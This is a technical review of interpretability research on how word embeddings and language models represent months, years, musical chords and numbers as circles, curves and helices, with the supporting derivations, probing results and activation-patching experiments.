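$$\sum_{d=0}^{n-1} c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+d)}{n} = \underbrace{\left[\sum_{d=0}^{n-1} c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{n}\right]}_{\lambda_k}\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{n}.$$

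The addition formula for cosines also produces sine terms, but they cancel because a word has the same co-occurrence with the word $d$ steps ahead as with the word $d$ steps behind. This leaves the original wave times the constant $\lambda_k$, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue. For $k = 1$, the cosine and sine waves together give each word the coordinates of a point on a circle.

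In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If $\sigma$ is the range of this decay, on a scale where the whole year has length 2, the wave with $k$ periods per year has an amplitude close to

$$a_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \pi^2 k^2 \sigma^2}} .$$

The formula is exact in the limit of very many words. The yearly wave is the largest, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle. But the formula implies that the twice-yearly wave is at least half as large, whatever the value of $\sigma$. This wave rises and falls twice on each lap, bending the ring into a saddle, like a Pringle crisp. Modell and colleagues saw this kind of bend in Mistral 7B.

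To test the theory, the researchers counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They computed the vectors from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ instead of running word2vec. The months formed the predicted ring. "May" was an exception because it is also a verb, so they left it out when computing the principal components.

The symmetry holds only approximately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane tested it in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), using text8, a Wikipedia extract of 17 million words. They first separated the month of May from the verb "may", then replaced the co-occurrence value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. These averages explained 87 per cent of the variation in the original values. The months' first four coordinates had an average cosine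 similarity of 0.96 with those the theory predicts, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled.

### Why years form a curve with two ends

Historical years also occur more often with their neighbours, but the sequence does not return to its start. Suppose four consecutive years have a co-occurrence of 4 with themselves, 3 with a year one step away, 2 at two steps and 1 at three. The rows of this matrix do not wrap round:

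$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After the average vector is subtracted, the years' two leading coordinates are $(-1.21,\ 0.50)$, $(-0.50,\ -0.50)$, $(0.50,\ -0.50)$ and $(1.21,\ 0.50)$, which form a U shape. The first coordinate puts the years in order, and the second separates the middle two years from the first and last.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates are again sine and cosine waves for a long run of years whose co-occurrence falls exponentially with the time between them. These waves do not complete a whole number of periods between the first year and the last, so the ends of the curve don't meet. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can read a word's position from such waves, with an error that shrinks as the probe uses more of them.

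The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve, except for kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in an unusually large number of articles. GPT-2's curve for the twentieth century departs further from the theory. Exact symmetry would make every step from one year to the next equally long, but Modell and colleagues found that the steps lengthen towards 1999. Co-occurrence statistics may explain why the years form an open curve in GPT-2, but this symmetry does not explain their spacing.

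### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues set the value for every pair of months in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, as if the months occurred together only by chance, and left all other entries unchanged. When they then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a ring in the correct order, again with "May" left out. The dot products between the months' vectors were even close to the deleted values.

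The missing information was present in other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", for instance, and "beach" does the opposite. The researchers model this by giving each seasonal word $i$ a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr).$$

Here $g$ is highest at zero and falls towards the opposite time of year. If the season is all that connects two words, averaging over the year gives

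$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr),$$

which depends only on how far apart their peaks are. The symmetry that the earlier proof had to assume now follows from the seasons.

The ring is robust because the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while only $12 \times 12 = 144$ entries of the matrix concern pairs of months. Changing these entries hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. The limit on dimensions is essential, because a model with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the deleted entries exactly and lose the ring.

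Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the ring when Karkada and colleagues analysed them together with the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it. These experiments altered a table of statistics for word embeddings. The researchers did not train a language model on altered text, which would test the cause of the model's circles more directly.

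### Circles that save space

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a network storing more features than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly studied unrelated features that are rarely active. Overlap is a problem for these features because an active one makes others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that correlated features sometimes merged and suspected a connection with PCA, but they had no general theory of such cases.

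Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between correlated features can be useful. They divided Wikipedia text into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each contained, as a list $x$ of zeros and ones. An autoencoder then compressed each list to a smaller number of dimensions and rebuilt it:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one word. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, as the months also did in a PCA of the original lists. "Christmas" pointed the same way as "December", so the presence of "December" in a passage helped reconstruct "Christmas". In a passage that named all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

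Whether features form a circle depends on how much the network compresses them. In a test with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the resulting interference. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Cyclic correlations therefore do not guarantee a circle. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements that exploit the correlations, because these arrangements need smaller weights.

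Prieto and colleagues used the same method on weekdays, which Karkada and colleagues did not test, and found a ring when they trained autoencoders on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to list the words that had already appeared in a passage, and the months formed a ring in its output weights.

### From Bach to the night sky

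Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries. Moving every month forward by one leaves the idealised table of co-occurrences unchanged, as does any combination of such moves. Such a set of moves is called a group. The researchers prove that when a group leaves a co-occurrence table unchanged, the word vectors consist of standard functions belonging to that group, called its irreducible representations. For shifts around a cycle, these functions are sines and cosines.

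Their main example uses counts of how often the 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords, occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion mirrors the chord, which turns major into minor. They averaged the co-occurrences over all pairs of chords that these operations make equivalent. This reduced the table from 300 independent numbers to 19, and the averages still explained 82.2 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.822$). Transposition alone gave $R^2 = 0.830$ with 26 numbers, so adding inversion worsened the fit only slightly. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords fit nearly as well.

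The resulting vectors lie on two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. Each follows the circle of fifths, so C is next to G, seven semitones away, while chords one semitone apart are 150 degrees apart. As with the seasons, the symmetry fixes which waves are possible, and the statistics determine which is largest. Pairwise statistics may also explain shapes other than circles and curves. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies a similar analysis to concepts arranged from general to specific.

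The researchers also examined stars and constellations, whose positions on the sky have the symmetry of a sphere. In five of seven language models, the hidden states for 188 of these objects contained the predicted patterns, called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The evidence that these patterns come from text is weaker. Of 24 astronomy books, the researchers kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated with the objects' positions at the 5 per cent significance level, though about one of the 24 would pass this test by chance. Vectors from these four books matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Because the researchers selected books that showed a related correlation, this match is less surprising than it would be in an unselected collection.

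### Do the theorems apply to language models?

The theorems describe fixed word vectors, but a language model changes its vectors from layer to layer according to context. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions for months and years with one language model, Gemma 2 2B. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The months formed a ring and the years an open curve, as in the word embeddings. They also tested one text embedding model, EmbeddingGemma, but only on US states. Its leading components varied gradually across the map, as predicted.

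Some features of Gemma's hidden states have other causes. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" lay off the ring in every layer. With the full sentence, this distortion faded from layer to layer as the context made clear that "May" was a month. A theory of fixed vectors cannot explain this change. The hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were also similar, because Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits and all three end in 35.

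Some evidence still suggests that pairwise statistics matter in language models. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that these models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention, averaged over a large body of text, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Co-occurrence could therefore affect the hidden states through attention. It may not be the only source of meaningful shapes. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) investigates when semantic geometry emerges in next-token prediction without it.

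### A circle without a calculation

The Wikipedia vectors are computed directly from a table of word counts, without a network that could use them to work out which month comes five months after November, yet the months still form a ring. Finding the same ring in a language model is therefore not evidence for or against the model calculating with it. The ring could come from word statistics alone, and a model could still learn to use it.

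In other networks, the task produces the circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers occurred together more often than others. The numbers' vectors still contained circles, because the calculation required sines and cosines. Accuracy was still 94 per cent when the researchers kept only the directions that carried these values, but fell to 3 per cent when they removed those directions and kept the rest.

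Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. The addition network's data had no correlations to match, so the circle had to come from the task. For months in a language model, this check cannot show whether the circle comes from the data or the task, because the correlations are cyclic and some questions about months also require modular addition. Telling the two apart requires intervening on the hidden states, for example with activation patching.

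## Numbers as a line plus several circles

The months share a single circle, but an integer's vector contains several, along with a straight direction for size. Zhou and colleagues found signs of these circles in GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520. The model has about 1.5 billion parameters.

### Peaks at 2, 5 and 10

In the Fourier transform of GPT-2 XL's embeddings, periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and the other pretrained models that the researchers examined had similar peaks. The period of 2.5 arises because last digits repeat every ten numbers. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which repeat one to five times in ten numbers. Of these five waves, only the one with period 3.33 was not prominent in GPT-2 XL.

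The peaks came from pretraining on ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with neither number above 260, and it answered 99.74 per cent of unseen questions correctly. The same architecture trained on these questions from random weights reached 94.44 per cent, and its embeddings had no peaks. The much smaller GPT-2 small reached 53.95 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent in all five runs when they gave it fixed pretrained embeddings and trained everything else from scratch. Pretrained embeddings evidently help with addition, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the waves, because the researchers used whole vectors, which also contain information about size.

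Fu and colleagues later found the same peaks in Llama 4, in DeepSeek-V3, in language models that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The peaks also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A peak does not guarantee that a probe can read a number's remainder from its vector. Fu and colleagues also found that training on addition alone can produce circles if the numbers are long enough to take several tokens, since the model then has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1000. With single-token numbers, the outcome depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

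### The generalised helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula. They describe the hidden state for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

The list $B(a)$ depends only on the number. The matrix $C$ has one column for each entry in the list, and each column is a direction in the model's hidden state. With a single period, the formula describes a helix, in which the numbers go round a circle as they advance along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the numbers go round four circles at different speeds as they advance along one line, and the list has nine entries.

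For the number 17, the entries are as follows.

| Part of B(17) | Remainder | Angle | Entries | Other numbers from 0 to 99 in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | – | – | 17 | none |
| Period 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.00, 0.00 | all other odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | 2, 7, 12, 22, 27, …, 97 |
| Period 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | 7, 27, 37, …, 97 |
| Period 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.48, 0.88 | none |

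The circles complement each other. On the circle of period 100, 17 and 18 are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. The numbers 17 and 27 coincide on all three small circles but are 36 degrees apart on the large one. The small circles therefore identify the last digit, which leaves ten candidates for the large circle and the line to distinguish.

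This representation contains more information than a model strictly needs. The circles of periods 2 and 5 already determine the last digit of 17, since 7 is the only odd digit that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, and the circle of period 100 has a separate position for every number from 0 to 99. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the interpretability company Goodfire calls the purpose of the small circles "something of an open question". Goodfire suspects that positions on large circles are imprecise and that parity therefore helps to tell 17 from 16 and 18. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles' size roughly increases with their period, which partly offsets the crowding of numbers on the largest.

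### Fitting the helix to GPT-J

Before fitting anything, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer for the integers from 0 to 360. They chose this layer over the embeddings because earlier work had shown it matters for numerical tasks. The Fourier transform of these states had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component was close to a straight line. When they included larger numbers, it broke sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of the space. Their addition problems use only numbers below 100 so that every answer is a single token in all the models they studied, and they cite the break as another reason for this limit.

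The fit itself has four steps:

1. Run the model on problems of the form $a + b$, with both numbers between 0 and 99, and save the hidden state at the token for $a$ in every layer.
2. Reduce these hidden states to their first 100 principal components. This loses almost nothing, because GPT-J reads from left to right and the text before $a$ is always the same, so each layer has only 100 distinct hidden states at this token.
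3. Use linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best predicts the components from the nine entries of $B(a)$.
4. Convert the result back from principal components to the model's own 4,096 coordinates, which gives $C$.

A regression on seven weekdays can fit almost any pattern, but a regression with nine functions on a hundred numbers is much more constrained. The fitted directions were mostly perpendicular to each other, with one exception being the sine of period 100, whose direction was similar to that of the line. From 0 to 99, this sine has a correlation of −0.78 with the numbers themselves, so the two are hard to separate. The sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions contribute to the fit.

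### Replacing a number with its fit

A good fit would show only that the hidden states have this shape. To find out whether GPT-J uses it, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran an activation patching experiment with the fitted vectors. Suppose the clean problem is $17 + 25$ and the corrupted one is $60 + 25$. They ran the model on the corrupted problem, replaced the hidden state at "60" with the helix for 17, and measured how much the score for the answer 42 rose:

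$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(a+b).$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token. The researchers averaged the change over 100 pairs of problems, using only problems that GPT-J could solve. They compared the helix with the real hidden state for $a$ and with three other approximations: the circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial with the terms $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the largest effect in any layer.

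| Task | Full hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

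On addition problems, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the full hidden state. Nine principal components reproduce more of the variation in the hidden states than any other nine directions can, but the helix restores the answer better, so it must be closer to the information that GPT-J uses for addition. The polynomial, which has as many terms as the helix but no periodic ones, had less than half the helix's effect.

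Removing the line reduced the effect only from 7.21 to 6.83. This small drop doesn't show that size hardly matters, because the circle of period 100 also arranges the numbers from 0 to 99 in order of size.

Several controls make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that 17 might have the entries for 62, the resulting helix no longer had a causal effect. When they fitted the helix on 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the other 20 per cent, the helix still did better than the principal components. Finally, they fitted a helix of period 100 without any number that ends in 3, then projected the omitted numbers onto it. These numbers landed about where they belonged, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95.

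The patching results show that the helix is largely sufficient for addition. To test whether it is also necessary, Kantamneni and Tegmark removed only its directions from the hidden state. This damaged addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. Fits to the second number, $b$, gave similar results to fits for $a$. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the helix and the circles also did better than the alternatives in most comparisons.

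### Where the helix falls short

The principal components did better than the helix on three of the six tasks. The gap was small for $x - a = 0$ but large for multiplication by 1.5, where the helix had an effect of 5.16 and the principal components 6.65. In integer division, the helix did no better than the polynomial. Even for $x - a = 0$, where GPT-J only has to repeat the number it has just read, the helix had only about two thirds of the effect of the full hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number vectors may have further structure that the model uses for other tasks.

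The evidence for the period of 100 is also weaker than for the other three. The researchers say they are cautious about waves with long periods, and that they chose 100 partly for its large magnitude and partly because our numerals are in base ten. The Fourier transform of the numbers from 0 to 360 could not have singled out 100, since the nearest available periods are 90 and 120. The causal tests used only numbers below 100, so they do not show whether the wave repeats, which would put 117 at the same position as 17. The break at 100 gives some reason to doubt that it does.

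The peaks depend somewhat on the range of numbers chosen. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added one more number, for a total of 361, the peak at period 2 disappeared because 2 does not divide 361. They acknowledge this sensitivity and rely on the patching experiments, in which the period-2 wave did matter.

### Models that split numbers into digits

All three models have a single token for each number below 100. The best evidence on models that read one digit at a time comes from *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024). The paper compares Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into digits, with Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number below 1000. Language models' errors had led Levy and Geva to suspect that the models store digits separately. When Llama added seven numbers, for example, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or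 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the others right.

Levy and Geva fitted a circular probe with ten positions for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000, using the hidden state at the number's last token. From the third layer on, the probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. Mistral's last token represents only one digit, so the model must have moved information about the other digits there from earlier tokens. When Levy and Geva wrote the same numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually no higher than 20 per cent, although base 5 did better than most. A single circle for the whole number, with 2,000 positions, gave the right answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

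The circle for the last digit is the same as the helix's circle of period 10. But a circle for the tens digit puts all the numbers from 10 to 19 at one point, whereas the helix's circle of period 100 spreads them along an arc of 32 degrees. Levy and Geva did not directly compare the digit circles with the helix.

Llama is the only model in which Levy and Geva tested whether the circles affect the answer. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15 per cent of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10 per cent for the tens digit, and about half of all answers came close. Picking a number at random would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, so the circles do affect the answer, although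 most attempts failed. Levy and Geva suggest that Llama may have other representations of the number, or that some of the information had moved to later tokens before they intervened at layer 3.

There is good evidence that digits can be read from circular representations in Mistral, but no test of whether the model uses them. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models such as Gemma 2 9B, which also splits numbers into digits, need additional steps to combine them.

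### Embeddings built from circles

If pretrained models learn circles for numbers, one can also supply the circles from the start. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, proposed an embedding that consists of nothing else. FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, gives every number a single token and uses one circle for each digit:

$$\phi(x, T) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{T}\right), \qquad T = 10^i .$$

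For a number with $m$ digits before the decimal point and $n$ after it, the periods range from $10^{-n+1}$ to $10^m$. For 17, the periods are just 10 and 100, and their entries match the last two rows of the table for $B(17)$. For 4.17, the periods are 0.1, 1 and 10, and the remainders are 0.07, 0.17 and 4.17. The smaller periods are needed because 4.17 and 4.18 are only 0.36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, but 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 0.1.

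The model adds this list of coordinates, padded with zeros, to the embedding of a general number token. To produce a number, it uses one pair of coordinates from its last hidden state for each digit. The decoder compares each pair with the ten points that represent 0 to 9 on a circle and picks the best match, so the model can output all the digits in one step.

Zhou and colleagues trained models of various sizes from random weights, using the Llama 3.2 1B architecture. On six-digit decimal addition, FoNE reached 99 per cent accuracy with 6,400 training examples, compared with 409,600 for ordinary tokens. They also compared FoNE with xVal, an earlier method that represents a number by multiplying one fixed vector by the number's value, and so uses a line without circles. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

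| Number encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| One token per digit | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
| Llama 3.2 tokenizer | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

In the ICLR version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues report that a 38-million-parameter model with FoNE did better on these operations than a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which is more than twenty times as large. But they trained the small model only for arithmetic, and they leave the use of FoNE in pretrained language models to future work.

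In the same experiments, adding circles based on periods 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference, since accuracy was already at or near 100 per cent. With period 5 alone, accuracy fell below 5 per cent on every task, because numbers such as 2 and 7 share a position. Zhou and colleagues believe that the extra circles in pretrained models make the representation more robust. Their results neither support nor refute this, because FoNE's embeddings are exact, so extra circles have little to correct.

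In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) compared FoNE with their own binary encoding. They trained small GPT-2-style models on ordinary text, comparisons and arithmetic together, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. With FoNE, the models learned addition but did poorly on multiplication and division. With the binary encoding, they were nearly perfect on all three. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose multiplication problems involved whole numbers of at most four digits.

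Kreitner and colleagues attribute the difficulty of multiplication to the circles. Adding 5 to any number turns each circle through a fixed angle, which handles carrying automatically. Multiplication has no such rule. In $17 \times 23 = 391$, for example, the 9 depends on all four digits of the two factors. A network that starts from angles has to recover the digits, multiply them, handle the carries and turn the result back into angles.

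## Fourier peaks and readable remainders: two different properties

Fu and colleagues show that a Fourier peak at period 10 in a model's number vectors doesn't guarantee that the vectors for 7, 17 and 27 lie close together, or that a probe can read the last digit from any number's vector. They trained several networks on the same text, and all of them developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A linear probe recovered the last digit from most of these networks, but did no better than guessing on one.

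### Scatter between and within residue classes

Take the integers from 0 to $N-1$ and a period $T$ that divides $N$. Let $C_r$ be the residue class with remainder $r$, $\mu_r$ the average of its vectors, and $\mu$ the average of all $N$ vectors. Fu and colleagues measure how far apart the classes are, and how spread out each class is, with two matrices:

$$S_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r}(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^\top, \qquad S_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^\top .$$

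The sum of the diagonal entries of $S_B$, written $\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$, is the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average. $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$ is the average squared distance between each vector and the average of its class.

The Fourier transform separates these two quantities. The harmonics of $T$ are the waves that complete a whole number of cycles in $T$ steps, which for $T = 10$ means periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Each of these waves has the same height at 7, 17, 27 and so on, so it survives when we average over the class. Every other available wave averages to zero. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at the harmonics, then

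$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N},$$

and the power at all the other periods, also divided by $N$, gives $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$. ($\Phi_T$ counts every wave except the one of period 2 twice, because the full transform contains a mirror image of each.)

The theorem shows that a linear probe needs some power at the harmonics to beat chance, because all the class averages coincide if $\Phi_T = 0$. It also shows that power is not sufficient. For any $T$, any amount of power and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there are vectors with more than that much power for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$.

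In the first part, a linear predictor is at "chance" when its expected loss is no lower than that of the best constant predictor. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting concepts from vectors, proves that all linear predictors are limited to chance in this sense exactly when the class averages coincide. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Accuracy can still be above chance when the averages coincide. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have the value 0. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. Logistic regression would not produce this threshold, because its loss is lowest when it gives every number the same score.

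### Twelve numbers on a line

Fu and colleagues prove the second part with vectors that have only one coordinate,

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m .$$

Here $r$ is the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, and $m$ is the block of $n$, the number of complete groups of $T$ below it. For example, if $T = 3$, $A = 10$ and $n$ runs from 0 to 11, the number 7 has remainder 1 and is in block 2, so its value is $10 + 2B$.

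| | Remainder 0 (0, 3, 6, 9) | Remainder 1 (1, 4, 7, 10) | Remainder 2 (2, 5, 8, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 20, 21, 22, 23 |
| B = 21 | 0, 21, 42, 63 | 10, 31, 52, 73 | 20, 41, 62, 83 |

With $B = 1$, thresholds at 5 and 15 separate the classes perfectly. With $B = 21$, the numbers lie along the line in their ordinary order, so the remainders repeat as 0, 1, 2. A linear classifier with three classes can cut a line into at most three intervals, and it gives one answer in each. It does best by answering 0 for the numbers from 0 to 3, 1 for those from 4 to 7 and 2 for the rest, which is right six times out of twelve. In general, it can be right at most $N/T + T - 1$ times. For last digits among 1,000 numbers, this limit is 109, or 10.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

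The class averages are 10 apart in both rows, so the power at period 3 is 400 in both, but the rest of the spectrum changes. With $B = 1$, the neighbouring periods, 4 and 2.4, each have a power below 1. With $B = 21$, they have powers of 294 and 158, so the peak at period 3 is still there but much less prominent. With $B = 30$, the values are $10n$, and period 3 no longer stands out, although its power is still 400.

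The theorem therefore concerns the amount of power at the harmonics, and this construction gives only a modest peak once the classes interleave fully. Random differences between numbers can make the classes unreadable even when the peak is much taller. The transform pools all the numbers, so the regular pattern adds up at a few periods while the power of the random differences spreads thinly over hundreds. A probe, however, has to classify each number from its own vector.

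### Three networks and a table of frequencies

To test whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. All used the Llama 3 tokenizer, so each integer from 0 to 999 had its own embedding. One model was a transformer. The others included Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM, which are recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward.

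The researchers report probe results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Kappa is 0 at chance and 100 per cent for a perfect probe, whatever the number of classes. At period 10, kappa was 85 per cent for the transformer and 78 per cent for Gated DeltaNet, which correspond to accuracies of 87 and 80 per cent. At period 2, kappa was 96 per cent for the transformer and 95 per cent for Gated DeltaNet. The LSTM stayed at chance for every period, although it had more Fourier power at the harmonics of 10 than the transformer did.

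These scores come from numbers held out when the probe was fitted. With 1,024 coordinates and only 1,000 numbers, a good fit to the training examples would be as uninformative as it is for the seven weekdays.

The plain number frequencies have the same peaks without any model. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) supports the idea that these peaks come from a preference for round numbers. In C4, a large collection of web text, numbers such as 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50 occur at least twice as often as their neighbours. But you can't work out a number's last digit from its frequency, and when the researchers ran the probe on the frequencies too, it stayed at chance. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the frequencies, which suggests that its embeddings contain little about numbers beyond how often they occur.

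The transformer and the LSTM differ in how the periodic pattern lines up with the rest of the variation. A probe works best along a direction $v$ in which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. The best available ratio is

$$J = \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}.$$

In the LSTM, $J$ was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. Fu and colleagues prove that the power only confines it to a range,

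$$\frac{1}{(T-1)\,c}\cdot\frac{\Phi_T}{N s_{\min}} \;\le\; J \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the within-class scatter in the direction where it is smallest, and $c$ is the ratio of the largest scatter to the smallest. The LSTM's value of $c$ was 8,569. At period 10 the upper bound is then about 77,000 times the lower one, so the power alone gives very little information about whether a probe will succeed.

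An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better, but adding residual connections helped. These connections let each layer add to a vector, as transformer layers do, instead of replacing it. With them, $c$ fell to 1,048 and kappa rose to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10, so not every network built from LSTM layers fails.

The optimizer also affected the scores but hardly changed the spectra. The table shows kappa at period 10, in per cent, for the optimizers Muon and AdamW. Mamba-2 is another recent recurrent network.

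| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached 29.3.

### What the text has to contain

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and changed the training data. Each change removed some of the information about which words and numbers occur together.

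| Training data | Kappa at period 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens per segment | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens per segment | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| 1 number token per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled at random | about 0 |

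The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained in every case. In the last row, the researchers replaced each number with a random draw that preserved only how often each number appears overall. These frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but the remainders become readable only if the model can learn from the context in which a number appears. The circle of months in word embeddings also comes from co-occurrence.

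Swapping the number sequences preserved realistic runs of numbers but broke their connection with the surrounding words. The large drop shows that the words matter. Other numbers matter too, since kappa fell from 85.4 to 45.0 when the model never processed two number tokens together. But part of that drop may have come from having less context to learn from, because the researchers separated the numbers by cutting the text into segments that could not exchange information.

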